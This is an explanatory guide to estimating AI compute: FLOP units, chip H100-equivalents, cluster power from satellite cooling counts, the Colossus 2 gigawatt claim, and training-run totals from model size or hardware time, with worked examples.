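# Measuring the growth of AI compute across cluster generations and forecasting from it

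## What AI compute is and how its growth is expressed

Compute is the arithmetic that computers do to build and run AI systems, or the capacity to do that arithmetic. A modern AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, and training it means gradually adjusting those numbers to improve its output. For the largest language models, training can take more than 10²⁶ (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) multiplications and additions. This number has risen about fivefold a year since 2020, according to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI hardware and models. Forecasters, companies and governments use this growth to estimate what AI systems will be able to do in a few years. The calculations are short, and errors come mostly from confusing units or quantities with similar names.

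### Operations, chips and clusters

The unit of compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one multiplication or addition of decimal numbers. FLOP/s measures speed in operations per second. The two are easy to confuse because many writers use "FLOPs" for a number of operations and "FLOPS" for operations per second. A figure that describes a machine should be in FLOP/s, and one that describes a finished piece of work should be in FLOP.

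Nearly all of this arithmetic happens on AI chips, processors that do many simple calculations in parallel. The common ones are Nvidia's H100 and later Blackwell chips, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. A chip's speed depends on precision, the number of bits it uses for each number. Halving the bits roughly doubles the speed, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, and developers have gone from 32 bits down to 8 or even 4. An H100 peaks at about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and about twice that with 8-bit numbers, so a speed stated without its precision is uncertain by a factor of two or more.

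Because chips differ so much, analysts often convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of shipments, divides each chip's peak 8-bit speed by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 does about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e. But these speeds come from specification sheets, and performance on real work also depends on memory and on the links between chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page lists a November 2026 finding by Jason Li that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while its 8-bit compute grew 2.6 times.

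A cluster is a set of chips connected by links fast enough for them to work on one job. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) assembled a dataset of about 500 clusters. Each had to stand on one contiguous campus and have at least 1% of the speed of the leading system at the time. The researchers calculated a cluster's speed by adding up the advertised peak speeds of its chips. As of March 2025, the fastest in the dataset was xAI's Colossus in Memphis, with 200,000 Nvidia chips and a speed of 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s at 16-bit precision.

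### A cluster has a speed, a training run has a total

The size of a training run is a total in FLOP, and it is the same whether the work took a month or a year. One formula connects it to the cluster:

total FLOP = peak speed in FLOP/s × seconds × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the peak speed that goes into useful training arithmetic. Chips lose the rest to waiting, for data or for each other, and Pilz and colleagues assume an average of 40%. Suppose that the whole of Colossus had worked on one model for 90 days, which is 7.8 million seconds:

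2 × 10²⁰ × 7.8 × 10⁶ × 0.4 ≈ 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP

This is close to the largest training run on public record, xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI estimates used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A cluster half as fast would reach the same total in 180 days.

The same cluster would finish a smaller run of 10²⁶ FLOP, which is a realistic size, in about two weeks. In December 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed that most of the models it had released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). So a company can have enormous clusters and still train good models with modest amounts of compute.

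News reports usually give the size of the cluster but not the total compute. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on 100,000 chips over 90 to 120 days, according to Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026). Training for 120 days means a third more arithmetic than training for 90, and an estimate of the total also requires the chips' precision and utilisation.

### Three uses of the same chips

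In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of writing. Reinforcement learning (RL) comes next. The model attempts tasks, and rewards for good answers make it more likely to repeat what worked. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, lists solving science problems and writing code among the skills models learn at this stage. Inference means running the trained model, including any reasoning it produces before its answer. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, describes the usual order in simplified form: building a large computer, pretraining a model on it, then drawing out its abilities with RL and other methods.

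Training and inference overlap. Reinforcement learning (RL) consists largely of running the model to produce attempts, so much of its arithmetic looks like inference. Companies also use compute for experiments that never lead to a released model.

Any figure for "training compute" therefore depends on which stages it includes. According to the chip analysts at SemiAnalysis, OpenAI built its o1, o3 and GPT-5 series on a single pretrained model, GPT-4o, and a year and a half of gains came from the later stages alone. A count of pretraining compute would show no growth over that period. Anthropic's figure of 10²⁶ does include RL, as backslashN (2026) pointed out in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong. Vladimir Nesov replied that the word "most" leaves room for the largest Claude models to have used more.

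Different uses of AI compute also compete for chips. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites one estimate that inference took 44% of OpenAI's compute. In the same article, Josh You of Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had around 500,000 chips at the start of 2025, and that a pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have needed at least 200,000 of them and probably more. In You's view, tying up about half the company's chips for three months "would be pretty irresponsible". GPT-5, released that summer, used less pretraining compute than the model before it.

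Outsiders can rarely see how a company divides its chips. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed compute allocation as one of three things the public should be able to track, and included a snapshot of the company's own numbers.

### Converting between growth rates

People express the same growth as a yearly multiple (5× a year), as orders of magnitude a year, or as a doubling time. An order of magnitude (OOM) is a factor of ten, so 100 times is two orders of magnitude. Writing g for the yearly multiple:

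OOM per year = log₁₀ g

doubling time in months = 12 × log₁₀ 2 ÷ log₁₀ g ≈ 3.61 ÷ (OOM per year)

Compute that grows 5× a year gains log₁₀ 5 = 0.70 orders of magnitude a year and doubles every 3.61 ÷ 0.70 = 5.2 months. If growth is given as "ten times in m months", the yearly multiple is 10 to the power 12/m. Ten times in 18 months is therefore 4.6× a year, and ten times in 24 months is 3.2× a year. Over five years the gap compounds, and the totals are roughly 2,200 times and 320 times.

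| Growth per year | OOM per year | Doubling time | Time to grow tenfold | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5× | 0.40 | 9.1 months | 30 months | 98× |
| 3.2× | 0.50 | 7.2 months | 24 months | 320× |
| 4× | 0.60 | 6.0 months | 20 months | 1,000× |
| 4.6× | 0.67 | 5.4 months | 18 months | 2,200× |
| 5× | 0.70 | 5.2 months | 17 months | 3,100× |

When several causes of growth act together, their multiples multiply and their orders of magnitude add. According to Pilz and colleagues, the fastest company clusters became about 3.0× faster each year between 2019 and 2025, and the largest training runs became about 1.4× longer. Together, these figures imply that training compute grew 3.0 × 1.4 = 4.2× a year, which matches other researchers' direct measurements. In orders of magnitude, the same calculation is 0.477 + 0.146 = 0.623. Adding the percentage increases would wrongly give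 200% + 40% = 240%, or only 3.4×.

The average annual growth factor over n years is the nth root of the total growth factor. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had about 100,000 H100e at the end of 2023 and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. Its compute therefore grew 17-fold in two years, or about 4× a year, since the square root of 17 is about 4.1. Dividing 17 by two would overstate the annual rate as 8.5×.

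Even specialists can make mistakes when converting doubling times to growth rates. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* converts a doubling time of 1.87 years to growth of 2.35× a year in a footnote, although the formula beside it gives the correct 1.45×. Anything that takes longer than a year to double must grow by less than 2× a year, and checking for this catches many errors.

### Four quantities that people confuse

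"AI compute" can refer to the largest training run, the largest cluster, everything one company uses, or all the chips in the world. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for around the end of 2025. For the largest cluster, the table uses the largest data centre site, which is what outsiders can observe.

| Quantity | Size around the end of 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Largest known training run (Grok 4) | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 5× a year since 2020 |
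| Largest single site (New Carlisle, Indiana) | 470,000 H100e | 3.3× a year since August 2024 |
| One company's total (OpenAI) | 1.7 million H100e | 4× a year, 2023 to 2025 |
| World stock of AI chips | 20 million H100e sold | 3× in 2025 |

The largest training run can grow faster than the largest cluster, because a company can run it for longer or give it a bigger share of the chips. Pilz and colleagues found that from 2019 to 2025 the largest company clusters had about ten times the speed that the largest training runs needed, so there has been room for this. A site can also have more than one cluster or user. The largest known site in November 2026 was Colossus 2, also in Memphis, at 1.5 million H100e, and Epoch AI lists three companies as its users. Its full capacity is better read as an upper limit on the capacity a single run there could use than as an estimate of it.

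A company's total compute includes all its sites and uses. OpenAI's 1.7 million H100e were more than three times what the largest site in the world held at the time. The total can also rise while training runs shrink. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in 2025, the year it released GPT-5, which had a smaller training run. The growth rate also depends on the unit. OpenAI reported its capacity as electric power, which grew about 3× a year, from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025. The same fleet's computing speed grew about 4× a year, because newer chips do more arithmetic per watt.

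The usual mistake in measuring the world's stock of AI compute is to use sales instead. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5× a year, down from roughly 6× in 2023. The stock is the sum of everything sold so far, and after such a surge it can grow faster than sales. If the world buys 1 unit of compute in one year, 6 in the next and 15 in the year after, sales in the third year rise 2.5× while the stock goes from 7 to 22, or 3.1×. Sold chips also take time to install. Epoch AI roughly estimates that 12 to 16 million of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 were running, which puts OpenAI's share between 10% and 15%.

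Leading companies' compute cannot grow faster than the world's total indefinitely. Suppose two companies hold 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their holdings every year while the world's total triples. Their share then grows by a third each year, and Epoch AI calculates that it would double in 2.5 years and reach about 80% within five.

### Why people forecast from compute

Compute is attractive to forecasters because outsiders can estimate it from chip sales, power connections and company accounts, and can state the factor by which they might be wrong. Companies also plan compute years ahead, whereas new ideas have no comparable schedule. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, and Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million H100e by January 2028. OpenAI told investors that it expects to go from 1.9 gigawatts in 2025 to roughly 30 by 2030, according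 to Mint's *Why was Claude Mythos really delayed?*. Models that used more compute have also generally performed better, and Epoch AI describes the story of AI progress as "dominated by scale". However, the link between compute and capability is looser than it looks on a chart. Some of the Claude models that took less than 10²⁶ FLOP set new performance records, which Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, credits to better algorithms, as Radar Digital reported.

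## Estimating the computing power of a cluster

The peak speed of a cluster is the number of chips in it multiplied by the speed of one chip:

cluster speed in FLOP/s = number of chips × FLOP/s per chip, at a stated precision

The hard part of estimating a cluster's computing power is finding the number and type of its chips. Companies announce chip counts loosely, sometimes before the chips are running, and one product name can mean one chip or two. A careful estimate therefore needs a second method, and the best is usually to estimate the cluster's electric power. Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so power can be estimated from satellite photos of the cooling equipment, which generally stands outdoors. Building permits and company spending provide further checks.

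### Speed and power per chip

Each row of the table describes a single chip, with peak speeds in units of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. IT power covers the chip and its share of the server, storage and networking, and the last column adds cooling and electrical losses.

| Chip | 16-bit speed | 8-bit speed | H100e | IT power | Power with cooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 0.31 | 0.62 (integers only) | 0.3 | 1.0 kW | 1.4 kW |
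| Nvidia H100 | 0.99 | 1.98 | 1.0 | 1.5 kW | 2.1 kW |
| Nvidia GB200 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 2.2 kW | 3.0 kW |
| Nvidia GB300 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 2.3 kW | 3.2 kW |
| Google TPUv7 | 2.3 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 1.1 kW | 1.3 kW |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 0.67 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 0.8 kW | 1.0 kW |

The speeds are the makers' specifications, but the power figures are rougher. Those for the H100, GB200 and GB300 start from SpaceX's *S-1/A*, a June 2026 stock market filing that discloses both chip counts and power in megawatts (MW). SpaceX had bought xAI, the builder of Colossus, that February. The table adds 14% to these power figures for equipment outside the servers, the same allowance that Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses for its data centre estimates. The A100 figure is a round number that Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* uses as an illustration. Google has said that a full block of 9,216 TPUv7 chips draws nearly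 10 MW, though that may leave out some shared equipment. The Trainium2 figure follows from Epoch AI's estimates for Amazon's New Carlisle site, assuming that the site holds only that chip. To account for cooling, the table multiplies IT power by Epoch AI's defaults, 1.2 at Google and Amazon and 1.4 elsewhere.

An H100 draws 700 watts on its own, less than half of the IT power a cluster needs per chip. Dividing a site's megawatts by the wattage on the chip's data sheet therefore gives more than twice as many chips as the site can run.

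With the H100's 8-bit speed of 1.979 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s as the unit, the H100e column makes it possible to add up a mixed cluster such as the original Colossus, now called Colossus 1. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year* lists 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 30,000 GB200s there. The H200 has more memory than the H100 but the same speed, so it counts as one:

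150,000 + 50,000 + 30,000 × 2.53 ≈ 276,000 H100e

Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) gives the same figure. But the conversion holds only for 8-bit work. Amazon's newer Trainium3 does about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at 8 bits, or 1.3 H100e, but at 16 bits it is no faster than Trainium2. For a company training at 16 bits, it would equal only two thirds of an H100.

### Worked example: 100,000 H100s

In mid-2024 several companies were racing to build clusters of 100,000 H100s. At 16-bit precision such a cluster has a peak speed of

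100,000 × 0.99 × 10¹⁵ = 9.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s

or 99 exaFLOP/s, an exaFLOP being 10¹⁸ operations. At 8 bits the same chips reach 198 exaFLOP/s.

Comparisons with older clusters sometimes mix 8-bit and 16-bit performance. In *100,000 H100 Clusters*, Patel and Nishball (2024) put the new cluster's peak at 31.5 times that of the 20,000 A100s that, by their estimate, trained GPT-4, but they compared 198 exaFLOP/s at 8 bits with 6.28 at 16 bits. At 16 bits for both clusters, the ratio is 15.8. The larger ratio is fair if developers did move to 8-bit training, because the A100 has no 8-bit floating-point mode, but a factor of two then comes from the lower precision.

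Power is just as easy to misquote. Patel and Nishball start with 700 watts for the chip, add 575 watts for the rest of the server, and then add about 10% for networking and storage. The cluster's power depends on where the count stops:

| What the figure includes | Power of 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|
| Chips alone | 70 MW |
| Complete servers | 128 MW |
| All computing equipment (IT power) | 140 to 150 MW |
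| Whole site with cooling | 180 to 210 MW |

SpaceX gives about 130 MW of "compute power" for its first 100,000 H100s, which matches the figure for complete servers. Patel and Nishball put yearly electricity use at 1.59 terawatt-hours, an average of 181 MW, so their figure must include cooling. "A 150-megawatt cluster" in a press report could refer to any of the last three rows, and the estimated chip count depends on which one is meant.

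Cost is a cruder check. Epoch AI assumes that each gigawatt (1,000 MW) of IT power requires $26 billion of servers and networking, plus $12 billion for buildings, land and electrical works. At those rates, a 150 MW cluster would cost $5.7 billion, including $3.9 billion for servers and networking. Patel and Nishball put the servers alone at more than $4 billion. Prices vary with the buyer and the chip, so this check can catch a claim that is several times too high but not one that is 20% too high.

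### Measuring a data centre from outside

Most companies do not publish the number of chips at a site. When a company doesn't, Epoch AI estimates the site's power from its cooling equipment, then the number of chips from the power. Its researchers find sites through news reports, permits and satellite images. Rows of fans, backup generators and electrical substations distinguish AI data centres from warehouses.

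The next step is to identify the cooling units, count them and measure their fans. Epoch AI has fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, and the model turns these measurements into a capacity per unit. Then:

IT power = capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead exists because the cooling units also remove heat from power supplies and lighting. At Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, the researchers saw seven cooling towers on one building, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and the model gave a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. They checked this against a permit for the same building, which listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute. The industry's rule of thumb is that each 3 gallons a minute carries away 4,396 watts, which gives a capacity of 212 MW.

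Epoch AI estimates the number of chips by dividing a site's IT power by the IT power per chip, which depends on the type of chip. A site with 150 MW of IT power has room for about 103,000 H100s, at 1.45 kW each, or 69,000 GB200s, which amount to 174,000 H100e. Mistaking one chip for the other therefore changes the estimate of computing power by a factor of 1.7, even when the power figure is right. Epoch AI infers the type from what the owner was buying about three months before the building opened. In Epoch AI's late November 2026 figures, New Carlisle has more power than OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas (1,037 MW against 824 MW) but less computing speed (818,000 H100e against 1,019,000), because Amazon's chips do less arithmetic per watt than Nvidia's latest.

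Permits for backup generators give another estimate of power, since owners often size the generators to carry the full load, though this is becoming less common at the largest sites. For Abilene, Epoch AI had six sources, whose figures ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building with cooling, and settled on 147 MW.

Epoch AI's analysis suggests that 80% of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For an estimate of 1,000 MW, that range is roughly 700 to 1,400 MW. Where the researchers had another figure for comparison, the cooling model's estimate was 77% to 118% of it. But they had tuned the model partly on those same figures, so its errors at new sites are probably larger. Estimates in H100-equivalents are less certain than the power estimates because the chip type is also uncertain.

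The worst errors come from misreading images. When Epoch AI first analysed a Microsoft data centre in Wisconsin, it mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious outside fans, so the model does not work for them. Outsiders can repeat the arithmetic more easily than the image analysis. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out that Epoch AI's public method does not explain this analysis in detail.

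These figures all describe capacity. According to Epoch AI, consumption averages 60% to 80% of capacity because of idle time and maintenance. A site that draws 700 MW on average may well have 1,000 MW of capacity.

### Worked example: Colossus 2

Colossus 2, in Memphis, is a good test of these methods because the owner later published chip counts for its early stages. In August 2025, SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2 First Gigawatt Datacenter* counted 119 air-cooled chillers on the site and estimated that they provided about 200 MW of cooling, enough for about 110,000 GB200 chips. SpaceX's filing ten months later described the first cluster there as having about 110,000 GB200 processors and 210 MW of compute power. Adding 14% to the power and multiplying the chips by 2.53 gives 239 MW of IT power and 278,000 H100e, as shown in the first row of the table below. The table combines Epoch AI's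 *Colossus 2* (2026) with its figures from late November.

| Date | Chips | IT power | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 110,000 | 239 MW | 278,000 |
| April 2026 | 220,000 | 490 MW | 556,000 |
| June 2026 | 440,000 | 946 MW | 1,112,000 |
| Late November 2026 | about 580,000 | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 |

The evidence is weaker for the lower rows of the table. SpaceX reported that the first two clusters were running, but for June it had said only that it expected to add at least 220,000 chips. Epoch AI concluded from the equipment on the site that SpaceX had added them. The cooling could support about 850 MW of IT power and the generators about 900 MW, both slightly below the 946 MW in the table. The number of chips in the last row is just the number of H100-equivalents divided by 2.53.

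In operations per second, the November figure is

1.475 × 10⁶ × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 2.9 × 10²¹ FLOP/s at 8 bits

or 1.5 × 10²¹ at 16 bits. This is about 15 times the speed of the 100,000-H100 cluster for a little over eight times the power. If the usual factor of 1.4 applies, the true figure could be anywhere from 1.05 to 2.1 million H100e.

### The gigawatt announcement

On 17 January 2026, Elon Musk announced that xAI's Colossus 2 was operational, called it the world's first gigawatt training cluster and promised 1.5 gigawatts in April. 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* (2026) reported on a satellite image and analysis that Epoch AI published within days of the announcement. According to the analysis, the site had about 350 MW of cooling, too little to run the planned 550,000 chips at full power even in winter.

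The table of chips leads to the same conclusion. At 2.2 kilowatts each, 550,000 chips need about 1.2 gigawatts, not counting cooling, and 350 MW of cooling can serve at most 160,000 chips. Epoch AI's figure for the IT power installed that week is lower still, at 239 MW, about a quarter of the announced gigawatt.

SpaceX's accounts also fit 239 MW better than a full gigawatt. The company reported $12.7 billion of capital spending in its AI business for 2025. At Epoch AI's $38 billion per gigawatt, 239 MW would cost $9.1 billion, while a full gigawatt would cost three times the year's spending. The reported total might not include leased chips, so the accounts alone are not conclusive. But in June 2026 SpaceX still described Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 together as about 1.0 gigawatt, and the two clusters it listed as running at Colossus 2 totaled 430 MW.

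Much of the press described the planned capacity as already running. Hardwareluxx's *Colossus 2 Supercomputer* reported that about 550,000 chips were already in use. The News International's *Elon Musk's xAI launches world's first Gigawatt AI supercluster* compared the cluster's current draw with San Francisco's peak demand. A forecaster who entered the gigawatt figure in a dataset for January would have recorded the site as four times its actual size and so underestimated its growth over the following months.

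Generator capacity, like an announcement, can overstate a cluster's computing power. In mid-May Cleanview, which tracks energy projects, estimated that the power plant supplying Colossus 2 had 59 turbines with a capacity of about 1,300 MW. Epoch AI's estimate for the computing equipment was 490 MW in April and 946 MW in June. Turbine capacity sets an upper limit on what a site can run, but an owner may install turbines well before the chips.

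With cooling included, Colossus 2 reached Musk's gigawatt by about June, five months after he announced it. Independent estimates can err in the other direction, because they are raised only once there is evidence. In September, Tom's Hardware reported Musk's count of 550,000 chips running at the site, or 1.39 million H100e. Epoch AI's estimate at the time was 1.11 million, and its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) still showed 946 MW on 6 November. Later that month the estimate rose by 300 MW to 1,246 MW. Some of the added chips had probably been running for weeks or months, so a jump in the estimate need not mean that capacity grew suddenly. Tesla Mag's *Colossus 2 doublera « d'ici 30 jours »* (2026) reports that on 6 December Musk promised to roughly double the 1,246 MW within about 30 days. The doubled figure should count as planned capacity until the site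 has the cooling for it.

### Errors in speeds, chip counts and sites

Nvidia usually advertises its chips' speed "with sparsity", a mode that doubles the peak by skipping zeros that occur in a fixed pattern. As far as Epoch AI knows, most of the largest training runs do not use it. The H100's peak at 8 bits is 3.958 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with sparsity and half that without it, which is called the "dense" figure. Confusing both sparsity and precision produces an error of a factor of four, since 100,000 H100s have a peak of 99 exaFLOP/s at 16 bits dense and 396 at 8 bits sparse. Dividing a new chip's sparse speed by the H100's dense speed also overstates how many H100s the new chip is equivalent to.

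Nvidia's product names can throw an estimate off by another factor of two. Strictly, a GB200 is a "superchip", a board with two B200 chips and an ordinary processor, and a GB200 NVL72 is a cabinet with 36 of these boards, or 72 B200s. But Epoch AI finds that industry sources who mention 50,000 "GB200 NVL72 chips" usually mean 50,000 single B200s. Dividing a cluster's power by the reported count can resolve the ambiguity. SpaceX's 110,000 "GB200 processors" had 210 MW, or 1.9 kilowatts each, which is right for one chip in its server. Boards with two chips would have needed about twice as much. Reading the count as boards would have doubled the estimate from 278,000 to 556,000 H100e.

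The remaining difficulty is deciding what counts as one cluster. Epoch AI groups buildings that share an owner or operator and stand less than about 10 kilometres apart, but warns that they may or may not be networked together. The name "Colossus 2" now covers several sites. ServerNews' *Spam и Gun Range* (2026) lists five across Memphis and Southaven, Mississippi, with room for about 1.2 million chips once all are complete. SpaceXAI intends to use one of the two newest, Gun Range, for training and the other, Spam, for inference. Adding the five sites together gives the company's capacity in the area, which is more than it could use for one training run.

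A single cluster can span several buildings. Patel and Nishball noted in 2024 that no single data centre building could take a new 150 MW installation, so a "100,000-GPU cluster" generally meant a campus of buildings. Whether the buildings should count as one cluster depends on the speed of the links. In one of Meta's earlier designs, for up to 32,000 chips, connections between groups of chips were seven times slower than those within a group, and engineers had to divide the work so that little data crossed between groups.

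A single headline can combine several of these errors. The 1.44 million chips in the Tom's Hardware report cover both Colossus sites and include 660,000 that Musk had only promised for the following months. Of the 780,000 that were running, 230,000 were at Colossus 1. That site's mixture of chips made it inefficient for training, and SpaceXAI had rented it to Anthropic for inference. Excluding it leaves 550,000 chips at Colossus 2, by Musk's count.

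## Estimating how much compute a training run used

A cluster's speed limits how large a training run can be, but a run may use only some of the chips for some of the time. There are two standard ways to estimate a run's total compute. The first is to calculate how much arithmetic was required, given the model's size and training data. The second is to calculate how much arithmetic the chips could have done while they were running. The two methods use different facts, so each can be used to check the other.

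### Counting from the model and its data

total FLOP = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts. Tokens are the pieces of text the model reads, each a word or part of a word.

The 6 is the number of operations per parameter for each token. In the forward pass, which predicts the next token, the computer multiplies each parameter by an input and adds the result to a running sum, which is two operations. In the backward pass, which works out how to adjust the model, the computer uses one multiplication and one addition to measure each parameter's effect on the error, and another of each to carry the error back to the previous layer. That adds four operations, for a total of six. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to its model database, uses the same ratio, multiplying the operations in the forward pass by three to get the total.

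"Active" matters because many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. If one eighth of the parameters are active for each token, using the full parameter count overstates the compute eightfold. The token count has to include repeats, so three passes through 5 trillion tokens count as 15 trillion. Some sources count a multiplication and the addition after it as one operation, so their totals need doubling before comparison with chip speeds.

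### Counting from chips and time

This is the formula used earlier for Colossus, with the cluster's speed split into chips and speed per chip:

total FLOP = chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is usually the least certain of these. Epoch AI puts it at 30% to 50% for large training runs, and prefers to estimate compute from the model when it can, because that avoids assuming a utilisation figure.

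Hardware failures are one reason utilisation is so far below 100%. Patel and Nishball calculate that if each network link in a 100,000-chip cluster fails once in five years on average, the first failure comes after about 26 minutes. If the developer has to restart from a saved copy of the model, the whole cluster repeats the work done since that copy was saved. Developers also repeat some calculations on purpose, because storing the results would take too much memory. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, recommends leaving these repeats out of a run's total. The utilisation figure should leave them out too.

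### Worked example: Llama 3 405B

Meta published unusually full details of its Llama 3 405B model in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). It has 405 billion parameters, all of them active, and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × 405 × 10⁹ × 15.6 × 10¹² = 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Meta reports the same total. It used up to 16,000 H100s, with a peak of 0.99 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each at 16 bits. At 40% utilisation, those chips together do

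16,000 × 0.99 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 6.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s

and would need 6.0 million seconds, or about 70 days. That is plausible for a model that came out in July 2024 with training data running to the end of 2023. The utilisation is realistic as well, since Meta measured 41% on 16,384 chips and 43% on 8,192.

The full cluster had 24,000 H100s. An outsider who knew only that figure and the run's 70-day length would have estimated 5.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 50% more than the true total.

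The formula also leaves out attention, the step in which the model compares each token with the ones before it. The omission matters little for short texts. With Llama 3's dimensions, attention adds about 4% to the compute per token when the model processes 8,000 tokens at a time, as it did for most of its training, and about two thirds at 128,000 tokens. Meta extended the model to that length in a later stage, where utilisation fell to 38%. The published figure of 3.8 × 10²⁵ matches the main stage alone, so the full total must be somewhat higher.

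### One cluster, several totals

Suppose a company runs 100,000 H100s for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. The total still depends heavily on how it uses them:

| Work | Precision | Utilisation | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 16 bits | 40% | 3.4 × 10²⁶ |
| Pretraining | 8 bits | 35% | 6.0 × 10²⁶ |
| Pretraining with more idle time | 16 bits | 30% | 2.6 × 10²⁶ |
| Reinforcement learning | 16 bits | 5% to 20% | 0.4 to 1.7 × 10²⁶ |

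The utilisation figures in the first two rows are the best that Patel and Nishball reported for very large models on H100s in 2024. Moving to 8 bits raises the total by three quarters because the usual convention, which the Frontier Model Forum and Epoch AI both follow, counts all operations equally regardless of precision. Part of the growth in training compute can therefore come from lower-precision arithmetic, without new chips.

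The last row uses a range from *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026). Utilisation is low in RL because generating attempts uses chips less efficiently than training on existing text. The right figure is very uncertain, and the article's appendix uses a range of 1% to 10%.

The hardware formula can also test a compute claim if it is solved for utilisation. Patel and Nishball estimate that GPT-4 took 2.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP on about 20,000 A100s in 90 to 100 days. At their peak 16-bit rate, those chips could have done about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in that time, so the estimate implies a utilisation of 40% to 44%, which is high but possible. A result of 90% would have meant that at least one of the inputs was wrong.

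Epoch AI gives a 90% range for its estimates. The range is a factor of 3 either way when the developer has published the details or Epoch has to assume only the utilisation. It widens to a factor of 10 when something like the numerical precision is unknown, and to 31 when the estimate rests mostly on guesses about chips and training time. GPT-4 is in the widest group because its details come from second-hand reports.

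Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4, 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, is also an outside estimate. 100,000 H100s would need 146 days to do that much computation at 16-bit precision and 40% utilisation. Even the narrowest of Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges would run from 1.7 × 10²⁶ to 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

### When chips and model size are unknown

When only the cost of a training run is known, dividing it by the hourly price of a chip gives the number of chip-hours, which the hardware formula converts into FLOP. In early 2025, Anthropic said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train and was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model, as Willison (2025) recorded. At $2 an hour, $30 million buys 15 million H100-hours, or about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 16-bit precision and 40% utilisation. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would have cost about $140 million, so Anthropic's two statements are consistent.

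Epoch AI also estimates compute from benchmark scores. It fits a curve to models whose compute and scores are both known, then uses the curve to find how much compute typically produces the scores of a new model. This assumes that the new model's developer is about as efficient as the others, so it will overestimate the compute used by a much more efficient developer. Epoch AI warns against using these estimates to study how compute affects benchmark scores, because the estimates are derived from those scores.

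### Counting the other stages of training

Pretraining once made up 90% to 99% of a model's training compute, according to a 2025 essay by Epoch AI and policy writers at Google DeepMind, so the formula for pretraining was nearly enough to estimate the total. With the growth of reinforcement learning (RL), that formula now leaves out too much. RL for DeepSeek's R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, took about a fifth as much compute as pretraining. At the time of the essay, the compute developers used to train models to reason was growing tenfold every three to five months.

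RL needs its own version of the formula. Generating an attempt takes only forward passes, at 2 operations per active parameter per token, and learning from the attempt takes the usual 6:

RL FLOP ≈ active parameters × (2 × tokens generated + 6 × tokens learned from)

A model with 100 billion active parameters might pretrain on 20 trillion tokens, then generate 10 trillion tokens of attempts in RL and learn from half of them. Pretraining takes 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and RL takes 10¹¹ × (2 × 10¹³ + 3 × 10¹³) = 5 × 10²⁴, or 29% of the total. But if utilisation is 40% in pretraining and 10% in RL, RL takes more than 60% of the chip time. So a company could correctly report that it spends most of its training time on RL even if most of the FLOP go to pretraining.

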